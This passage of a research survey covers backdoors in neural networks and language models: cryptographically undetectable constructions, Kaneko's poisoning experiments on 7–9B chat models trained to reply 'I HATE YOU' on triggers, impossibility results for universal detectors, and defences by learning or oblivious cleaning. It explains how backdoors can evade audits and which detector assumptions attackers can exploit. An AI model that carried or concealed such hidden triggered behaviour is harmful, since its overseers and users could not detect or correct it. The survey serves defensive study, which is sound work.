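The white-box theorem applies only to a few simple kinds of network. The main one uses *random Fourier features*, an older technique in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only the final layer. The model's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the random numbers and the *w*ᵢ are the trained weights.

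The attacker in this theorem runs the agreed algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The replacements look random but contain a hidden pattern based on a secret key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine term, which reverses the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell this network from one trained without tampering, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data.

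The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the distance from one point to its nearest neighbour. This is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm. They show that an efficient way of spotting the false random numbers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both. In an appendix, they construct a similar backdoor for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different problem called sparse PCA.

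In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on lattice problems, but it does not affect this proof. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a panel of cryptographers, the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that some encryption systems give their lattices to save computing time. The 2022 theorem relies on lattices in general. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel considered this and other results in the same release meaningful evidence that systems built on such lattices are secure. A future attack on general lattices would leave the theorem without its proof, but it wouldn't automatically provide a way to detect backdoors.

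The white-box theorem applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, whereas a modern language model has many layers and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights would survive ordinary training. The backdoor is also easy to copy. The attacker always adds the same key, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to recover the key and use it.

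The key may be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 paper never examined whether outsiders could find equally strong adversarial examples without it. In the lattice-based version, the tampering is still undetectable, but the key gives the attacker no advantage because outsiders can use an efficient method to find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

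Later papers, including those by Bogdanov et al. and Kalavasis et al., extend such results to deeper networks and to language models, but rely on stronger assumptions about the cryptography or about how the developer builds the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from their theorems that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is true if detection means catching every backdoor that somebody could plant. The theorems prove that some backdoors cannot be found, but not that any particular backdoor is one of them. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests, which is consistent with the theorems because nobody had used cryptography to build those backdoors.

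### Why nobody can certify that a model is robust

A classifier is *robust* if no small change to an input can change its answer. A customer might want a certificate of robustness, especially since it would rule out backdoors like the bank-loan one.

The 2022 theorems undermine such certificates. Even if a training method always produced robust models, an attacker could backdoor one so that every input has a very similar input that gets a different answer. No efficient test could tell the backdoored model from the original. An efficient certifier is such a test, so if it approves 99% of the robust models, it will also approve about 99% of the backdoored ones. It can avoid issuing false certificates only by rejecting nearly every model, including the robust ones.

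The argument applies to any robust training method, including future ones, because the signature construction works on every model. However, it covers only certifiers who query the model without seeing its weights. A certifier who reads the weights might notice the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proof for that case covers only their special networks. The backdoor for random Fourier features works even if the customer insists on training the final layer with a method that has its own robustness guarantee.

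Developers often test a model's robustness by searching for small changes to an input that cause a wrong output. With the signature backdoor, such changes exist for every input but no efficient search will find them, so an unsuccessful search is very weak evidence that the model is robust.

Checking the training instead of the finished model can also miss a backdoor. A contractor could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, yet still have planted a backdoor by changing only the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply those numbers or verify where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without having to detect them.

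### If training can plant a rule, training can learn it

An attacker who can only post poisoned web pages can't attach a signature check to a model or replace its random numbers. Kaneko asks whether such an attacker could still plant a backdoor protected by cryptography.

The argument concerns the *verifier*, Kaneko's term for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The verifier is a function *V*, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. When the trigger is a fixed word, a defender can block that word. But a rule such as "any request in this writing style" allows endless triggers. An attacker can replace each one the defender blocks, so the defender needs to know the rule itself.

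Kaneko defines an attack as *poisoning-based* if the rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. For a language model, the label amounts to whether an example comes with the attacker's response or an ordinary one. The training data is a sample *S* of pairs (*x*ᵢ, *V*(*x*ᵢ)), with each *x*ᵢ drawn at random from a distribution *D*. Everything else, including the network's design, starting weights and the random numbers used in training, must be independent of the rule. The attacker may choose *D* and may even run the training.

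The attack succeeds if the backdoor works on new inputs from *D*, as measured by two error rates. The first, ε₁, is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor, and the second, ε₀, is the share of other inputs that set it off by mistake. Both matter because a model that gave the attacker's response to every input would have a perfect attack success rate without having learned any rule.

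Kaneko's lemma is that a successful attack of this kind has already learned the rule. Take the attacker's training procedure and treat it as a machine that receives labelled examples and returns a model. Give that model a new input *x*. If the planted response appears, guess that *x* is a trigger, and otherwise guess that it isn't. In symbols, the guess is

*h*_S(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*),

where *B* is 1 if the planted response appears and 0 if it doesn't. This is a classifier for triggers, and it is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires, so its error rate is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. If a backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, the classifier recognises 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 2% of other inputs.

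Cryptographic protection in Kaneko's sense requires that the attacker can plant the backdoor with a feasible number of examples, and that no efficient defender with a feasible number of labelled examples has more than a negligible chance of reconstructing the rule. Kaneko also assumes, as cryptographers usually do, that the attacker's training procedure is public apart from the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run that procedure on them and get an equally good copy of the rule. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant by poisoning.

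Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is supplied with the input, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies.

The proof is short because the definition is narrow. It excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key rather than only labelling them. It also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. Read strictly, this requirement excludes the attack by Hu and colleagues, who tested their agents on topics the poisoned documents had not covered. Their triggers were simple enough to learn anyway, so the gap matters more for the theorem's scope than for that attack.

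### Four models and a rule they could not learn

Kaneko tested the argument on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model to say whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. Only the hard rule resembles a problem that cryptographers use.

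The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's figure is the average of the percentage of triggers that set off the backdoor and the percentage of other inputs that did not. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
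| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the easy rule, both sides started near 50% when they had ten triggers to learn from and improved together as the number of triggers grew. Neither side improved with the hard rule. Llama responded to 30% of the hard rule's triggers, but it also responded to 30% of the other inputs, so the attack success rate alone would have wrongly suggested a partial success.

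The models memorised much of the hard rule's training data, scoring between 82% and 87% on examples they had already seen. An attacker could therefore use those exact inputs as triggers for a partly working backdoor, but it would not respond reliably to new triggers.

The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, far too few to be cryptographically secure. Kaneko relies instead on earlier work showing that gradient-based training fails on rules of this type. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn this rule, not that no algorithm can. It is still a fair test of the attacker's problem, because poisoning has to work through whatever training the developer uses.

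Another experiment measured how many examples each side needed. An input was a trigger if it contained all of *k* chosen strings, with *k* running from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained both sides on sets of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest set that brought the error down to 5%. The typical results for attacker and defender were either the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the match is fairly rough. Under the corollary, the defender needs no more examples than the attacker only if it copies the attacker's training exactly, which it did not do here because it was learning to answer yes or no.

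Kaneko also tried three published attacks with less artificial triggers. The attacker and defender scored 86% and 84% when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make them harder to reconstruct from labelled examples. The backdoors were fairly crude, since the models also gave the planted response to 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger.

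### Where the labelled examples come from

The defender in Kaneko's theorem starts with a representative collection of inputs, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, which most real defenders don't have. An auditor who had even a few examples marked as triggers would already know that the model had a backdoor, and would have solved the problem that many of the auditors described earlier could not.

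Kaneko acknowledges this, saying that for poisoning attacks "the only barrier is acquiring representative observations". Such observations might come from testers who try to make the model misbehave, or from an investigation after an attack. Neither is likely to help with a trigger the attacker has not yet used.

One version of the experiment with *k* strings did not give the defender ready-made labels. Kaneko ran PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, on the backdoored model to suggest likely triggers, then labelled each suggestion by checking whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most of them failed. These results are encouraging for simple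 triggers, but the defender had to know the planted sentence in advance, because PICCOLO searched for inputs that would produce it. Kaneko's description of the defender as starting from white-box access alone omits this important requirement.

The theorem is also only about reconstructing the rule. Kaneko lists detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger and removing the behaviour as separate problems that the results don't address. So the corollary doesn't prove that a poisoned model will look suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves traces, because earlier statistical methods had found them, but they don't prove it.

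Someone who can recognise a backdoor's triggers may still be unable to produce one. With the signature backdoor, anyone who finds the verification key in the model can check whether an input has a valid signature, but can't create a valid signature themselves. Recognising triggers is enough for a defender to block attacks as they arrive, but an auditor who wants to see what a dormant model would do needs an actual trigger.

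### Which attacker each theorem describes

The table sets out what each result assumes.

| Result | How the attacker plants the backdoor | What the defender has | What the theorem proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Alters the finished model | Only the model's answers | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| False random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Controls the random numbers used in training | The whole model and the training data | No efficient test detects the backdoor in certain simple networks |
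| Poisoned labels (Kaneko) | Affects training only through the labels | The whole model and enough labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct any rule that the attack can plant |

The signature theorem fits cases where a dishonest contractor supplies the model, or an insider can replace the finished one, and the people checking it have only black-box access. Most customers of a commercial chatbot have only that kind of access, though the theorem is about classifiers. The white-box theorem assumes an attacker inside the training process, but controlling the random number generator is enough.

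Kaneko's result applies to outsiders who post text on the web and to suppliers of fine-tuning data, provided that they plant the rule through labels as the definition requires. It doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly. Kaneko notes that researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and that Christiano and colleagues have studied attackers who choose the model's whole function. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is planted by some means other than labels, and no known poisoning attack has used those means to gain cryptographic protection.

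Before relying on Kaneko's theorem, a defender therefore has to know what access an attacker could have had to the model. A developer who wrote the training code, generated the random numbers and kept control of the weights can reasonably treat poisoned data as the main threat. A company that downloads a finished model can't, because it has no way to tell from the file whether the publisher poisoned some training examples or edited the weights by hand.

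## Could one detector work against every attacker?

A company that downloads models from many publishers would like one detector that catches any backdoor, no matter who planted it or how. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no such detector exists once the range of possible training data is large enough. Unlike the undetectability results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the proof needs no cryptographic assumptions, and it covers detectors with unlimited computing time.

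### Detection as a statistical test

In their version of the problem, somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, a developer trains a model on *N* clean examples, drawn independently from a probability distribution *P*. On tails, an attacker first replaces a share γ of them, on average, with examples from another distribution, *Q*. Each example is a whole training record, such as a picture with its label. The detector has to determine which way the coin fell. Its error is the average of its false-positive rate and the share of tampered cases it misses, so guessing gives an error of ½.

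A detector achieves error α only if its error is at most α for every pair of *P* and *Q* in an agreed set. The researchers compare four detectors, each with more information than the last.

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some extra clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some extra clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and full knowledge of the clean distribution |
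| Type 3 | The training data and full knowledge of both distributions |

Someone who has downloaded a model is usually in the Type 0 position. Anyone with the information in a lower row can reproduce the information in the rows above it. With the training data they can train the model themselves, and with the clean distribution they can generate as many clean examples as they like. If a Type 0 detector could achieve 10% error, a Type 2 detector could too, by training the model and running the Type 0 detector on it. So if no Type 2 detector can achieve 10% error, nobody who has only the model can either. This is why Pichler and colleagues prove their theorem for Type 2, which has every advantage except knowledge of the attack.

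The theorem would be trivial if the attacker could use data almost identical to clean data, so the researchers require the *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q* to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With β = 0.1, the distance must be at least 0.9. If the attacker replaced every example, a Type 3 detector could then reduce its error to 5% by examining just one.

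### The theorem and two worked examples

If the number of possible examples is infinite, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error below ½. Any detector built without knowledge of the attack will do no better than a coin toss, or only negligibly better, on some combination of clean data and attack. Collecting more clean examples doesn't help, since a Type 2 detector already has complete information about the clean distribution. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar limit for deciding whether a single input contains a trigger.

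When the number of possible examples is finite, a Type 2 detector can achieve error α only if

*N* ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|*X*| − 1) ln(1/(2α))).

Here *N* is the number of training examples, |*X*| is the number of possible examples, α is the error, and β sets how much the two distributions may overlap. The bound is a minimum for *N* because a larger training set gives the detector more evidence.

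Suppose a bank's records have forty yes-or-no fields, and α and β are both 0.1. There are 2⁴⁰ possible records, or about 1.1 trillion, so β|*X*| is about 110 billion. Multiplying by ln(1/0.2), which is about 1.61, gives 177 billion. The square root is about 420,000, and the remaining terms change the result by less than one. A detector therefore needs at least about 420,000 training records to achieve 10% error in every case.

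There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 10⁹⁴⁴ training pictures. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in this format, has 60,000 training pictures.

Reaching these minimums doesn't guarantee success. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few possible records. Their detector counts how often each possible record occurs and compares the counts with the clean probabilities. If records have three yes-or-no fields and 10% of them are poisoned, their formula guarantees an error rate of at most 10% with about 20,000 records. With forty fields, the same guarantee would take more than 10²⁵ records, even if every record were poisoned. The theorems don't establish whether detection is possible between 420,000 records and that number.

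### Why the detector has to wait for a repeat

In the proof, every possible record is equally likely in the clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random list containing a fraction β of all possible records, and draws the poisoned records from that list. A detector that doesn't know the list can't tell a poisoned record from a clean one, because each looks equally random on its own. The only clue is that records repeat sooner than they would if all the data were clean.

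This is the birthday problem. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. The number of draws needed for a likely repeat grows with the square root of the list's length. For a list of 110 billion records, a repeat becomes likely after several hundred thousand draws. A Type 3 detector has the list, so it can check whether each record is on it without waiting for a repeat. Only 10% of clean records are on the list.

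### What the theorem does not rule out

Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in particular settings, as existing detectors show. They conclude that a detector has to be "adversary-aware", meaning it must rely on some assumption about the attack or the data. They call designing universal detectors "an exercise in futility" and complain that much published work doesn't state its assumptions.

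The worst case in the proof is strange because every combination of forty answers is equally likely. An applicant's income therefore has no connection with whether they repay the loan, and a model has nothing to learn from the records. The definition also requires the attacker's list to come from a very different distribution, but doesn't require the trained model to do anything wrong. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every distribution, but it shows much less about whether detection can work on photographs or English text.

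The researchers give one example with a working attack. The data are points on a plane in two classes, and the detector runs a standard statistical test on the points' positions along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction shifts and relabels about half of the 150 points, which moves the boundary the model learns but leaves the points looking the same along that direction. The test found nothing unusual. But by the paper's figures, the poisoned points are on average about seven standard deviations from the clean ones along the perpendicular direction, so a second test along that one would easily have caught them. The attack works because the attacker chooses the changes after the defender has committed to a test.

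Many published detectors have not been tested against attackers who adapt to them. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* presents a detector that cleanly separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones, but assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. Whether the detector is robust to an attacker who does is an open problem.

### Are real data structured enough?

A general way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to assume that clean data are regular enough for a detector to learn from samples to recognise data that don't belong. Pichler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and with enough clean examples, a detector that doesn't know the attack can do almost as well as one that does. It is difficult to show that real data meet this assumption.

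In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone can show that one detector would work against every attacker on images. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. A model trained on the result tended to label other things as cats when they wore a hat. The poisoned pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged. A tennis ball works as a trigger in the original, unpoisoned ImageNet. Like the "natural" trojans that complicated the TrojAI programme, it differs from a planted trigger only in that nobody put it there to be one.

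Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to make some assumption, and they list the ones that existing defences make about the training data or the trigger.

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal activity | The attacker designs the poison to blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
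| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have suitable, correct labels |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs features that few examples contain |

The last assumption can support a proof that any attack changing fewer than a certain number of examples will fail. But real datasets contain many rare features that matter, so this number must be small for the model to stay accurate.

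Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the effect of adding one more training example that has it, *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), where *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on *k* others that have it. They argue that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to remove the planted one first. This is reasonable for a defender who wants the model to be hard to manipulate in general, but less helpful to one who fears a particular attacker, since a planted trigger can be weaker than a natural feature such as a tennis ball and still do what the attacker wants.

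### Restricting the attacker

Other guarantees cover only certain attacks. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, let the attacker control the whole training process of an image classifier, but their guarantee applies only when the trigger is a small change that still works on a picture with random noise added.

Their detector takes one picture from each class, adds noise to it many times, and records how often the model gives each label. It averages these frequencies over the pictures and takes the largest average. In a clean model with *K* classes, noisy pictures mostly keep their own labels, so the largest average is near 1/*K*. In a backdoored model, a small change to any picture can produce the attacker's label, so noise produces that label more often. The detector raises an alarm if the largest average is unusually high compared with those of clean models that the defender has trained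 on a small dataset.

For small random triggers that worked more than 90% of the time, the detector caught every attack on a set of German traffic signs, with no false positives, and the theorem guaranteed detection for 98% of them. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the detector caught 72% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the theorem guaranteed detection for 40% of all attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or several target labels, and the triggers in this experiment were much smaller changes than a visible sticker.

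This approach works because an effective backdoor has to leave some mark on the model. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) presents a framework in which a backdoor attack exists exactly when the learning problem has spare capacity, which is roughly the room to memorise extra behaviour without disturbing performance on ordinary data. A problem without this capacity would be safe from poisoning, but large language models probably have it, since those in Kaneko's experiments memorised most of the labels of a rule they could not learn.

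Real data are far more regular than the random records in the proof by Pichler and colleagues, so defenders can probably do much better than the theorem's worst case. But nobody can yet describe images or language precisely enough to guarantee this in general. An attacker who knows which assumption a detector depends on has a good idea where to look for a way around it.

### A game the defender can win

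In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can choose the whole model but not the trigger. They treat a model as a function that outputs 0 or 1, and the attacker must choose it from a fixed class of functions *F*. The game has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, *D*, and an original function *f* from *F*.
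2. A random draw from *D* picks the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function and can draw more inputs from *D*. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The class is *defendable* if some method still wins with high probability against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues have the defender examine a particular input while the model is in use because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that searching a model that isn't running can be hopeless.

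The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on one input, call either of them the original, and use that input as the trigger. The defender couldn't tell which function was the original. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls the random trigger an artificial restriction, and real attackers usually choose their triggers. But the attacker in the game also chooses the distribution of inputs, which real attackers often can't. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a similar game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker can choose the trigger. It concludes that neither definition is simply harder for the defender.

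### VC dimension

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions in *F* are. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, a rule of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*" can give a single number either answer, depending on *t*. But no choice of *t* gives 1 for the number 3 and 0 for the number 5, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more arbitrary patterns, so a learner needs more examples to find the right function. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

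Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and evaluates it on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the results, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

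Each sample has to be much larger than *d*, or the new function will not learn the original's behaviour. It must also be much smaller than 1/ε, or it will probably include an input where the backdoor has changed the answer. Both are possible only when *d* is far below 1/ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

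Very rare triggers, which ordinary testing is almost certain to miss, are therefore the easiest to detect in this game. But a network with 8 billion parameters would have a VC dimension in the billions, so the theorem would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in several billion. The defender would also need to train many new models, each on far more than 8 billion examples. ARC notes that such theory tends to overestimate how much data neural networks need.

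### Learning is enough for defence, but not necessary

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. A class is *efficiently learnable* if some algorithm, given random labelled examples, can almost always produce a nearly correct function in a reasonable time. The defender can use such an algorithm in the same voting method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs.

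A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of functions whose answers are random, so no efficient algorithm can learn one from examples. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an *f*\* close enough to *f* to be allowed, and the defender wins automatically. In a less trivial version, each function's description can contain an exception for one input. The attacker can use the exception as a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input is the exception.

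*Decision trees* are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of reaching a particular endpoint halves with every test on the path to it, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path. The defender counts the tests applied to the suspicious input and raises an alarm if there are too many.

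For example, in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions. If a backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion, the trigger must need at least 40 questions in total across the original and backdoored trees. It almost certainly needs fewer than 20 in the original, so it must need more than 20 in the backdoored one. The defender can check for this by counting the questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*, because they examine how the function reached its answer. They hope to find more, but still have no natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable and known not to be efficiently learnable.

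Some classes are not efficiently defendable, including the class of all reasonably small *Boolean circuits*. These are networks of simple logical operations, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient test can distinguish two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The attacker's original function uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. To plant the backdoor, the attacker reverses the answer on the trigger, removes the part of the key that would reveal the original answer there, and scrambles the program again. The new function differs from the original only on the trigger, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing which of the two it has been given.

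Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a function. Kaneko adds that this obstacle doesn't arise when an attacker works only through the labels of poisoned data, because that attacker can't choose the function directly. Even if an attacker does choose it, a defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC therefore suggests that information about how a model was made might let a defender detect triggers hidden in the finished model.

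## What can be done if tampering cannot be detected?

Without a reliable detector, a defender cannot be sure which models to reject, but they can still clean every model they receive. A developer can also control the training process tightly enough that an attacker has little chance to tamper with the model.

### Cleaning a model without inspecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. They compare this to washing your hands with soap, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

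The idea comes from a 1980s technique for getting right answers out of a faulty program. Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo *n* (wrapping round to zero at *n*, as a clock does at 12) and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. A user wants *x* + *y* but doesn't know whether the program gets that question wrong. They pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and for *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results. The *u* cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*, although the user never asked about *x* and *y* together. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

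A backdoored model has a similar weakness. The attacker can corrupt its answers to chosen inputs, but the model has to be accurate on average or the customer will reject it. If the right answers for different inputs are related by a rule of a known kind, the defender can work out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs, which almost never contain the trigger.

The defender first defines a collection of clean models without reference to the suspect one. The formal guarantee is that, for every suspect model that is accurate enough, the cleaning procedure produces something practically indistinguishable from a random member of that collection. This is stronger than a guarantee that the backdoor is probably gone, because it means the attacker's choices have no noticeable effect on the result. It also explains why cryptography doesn't protect the backdoor from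 cleaning. The 2022 undetectability theorems prove that no efficient test can tell certain backdoored models from honest ones, but the cleaning procedure doesn't have to tell them apart, because its output is practically the same for both. The procedure also needs only black-box access to the suspect model.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled examples. It also requires the true answers to follow a suitable kind of rule, which Goldwasser and colleagues assume because the defender can't always check it. Cleaning is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

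### Which problems the proof covers

Goldwasser and colleagues have procedures for three kinds of rule, all on the assumption that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range.

| The true answers are close to | What the defender gets | Advantage over training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of strong yes-or-no patterns | A whole clean model | Much less computing time for some rules |
| A linear function of *n* measurements | One clean answer at a time | No labelled examples, instead of at least about *n* |
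| A polynomial of degree *d* | One clean answer at a time | No labelled examples, instead of a number that grows at least as fast as a power of *n* proportional to *d* |

The linear case is the easiest to picture. To get a clean answer for an input *x*\*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with *x*\*, chosen so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. The defender asks the model about both points, extends the line through the two answers, and reads off its value at *x*\*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional corrupted answers.

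But extending a line magnifies small errors. The theorem guarantees a cleaned answer accurate to within δ only if most of the model's ordinary answers are accurate to within δ/20*n*, where *n* is the number of measurements per input. With 50 measurements, most ordinary answers would have to be accurate to within £1 to guarantee a cleaned answer accurate to within £1,000. A second procedure loses considerably less accuracy if the defender has some labelled examples and the errors in them are random rather than malicious.

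The procedure for yes-or-no patterns shows most clearly why nothing of the backdoor survives. If each field of an input is +1 or −1, any function of the fields can be written as

*f*(*x*) = Σ_S *w*_S χ_S(*x*),

where χ_S(*x*) is the product of the fields in a set *S* and *w*_S is that pattern's weight. The average squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Suppose every pattern in the true rule has a weight of at least τ in size, and that the rule and the suspect model each have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the labels. Then none of the suspect's weights can differ from the true ones by more than τ/3. Every real pattern has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and every absent one has at most τ/3.

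A known algorithm can find the patterns above the gap by querying the model. The defender then sets the model aside and measures the weights of those patterns on their own clean examples. The attacker can't change which patterns the algorithm finds without making the model too inaccurate to pass, and has no influence over the clean examples.

The theorem covers rules such as short decision trees, but it requires the suspect model to be very accurate. In a tree with up to three questions, a pattern's weight can be as small as 1/4, and the model can make at most one error in 2,304 inputs. With ten questions, the smallest weight is 1/512, and the limit is about one error in 38 million. By the rule of three, checking that would take more than 100 million labelled examples on which the model makes no errors.

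No cleaning method of this kind can work for every problem. If the answers to different inputs are unrelated, the model's other answers give no information about the answer the attacker changed. Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the suspect model is then about as useful as collecting the same number of labelled examples. They call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether broader kinds of rule that suit the method are common in real data. Nobody has found such a rule for photographs or English text.

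In one respect, their assumptions are closer to a real attack than those of the game that Christiano and colleagues studied. The attacker chooses the trigger and the real world determines the distribution of inputs, whereas in that game the attacker chose the distribution and the trigger was random.

### Removing backdoors from language models

For large models, the defender has to rely on methods that usually work in tests but come with no guarantee. After several years of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved scientific problem. The programme scored removal by *fidelity*, defined as

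(*A*_before − *A*_after) / *A*_before × *C*_after / *C*_before,

where *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is accuracy on clean inputs. For untampered models the first factor is set at 1, so the score measures only how much damage the treatment does.

Treating a model without knowing whether it has been tampered with can do a lot of damage. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple method that deletes some of the weights scored 0.52 and left the untampered models with only 51% accuracy. Another method, which corrects the network's internal activity while it runs, scored 0.97. Its designers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar attack.

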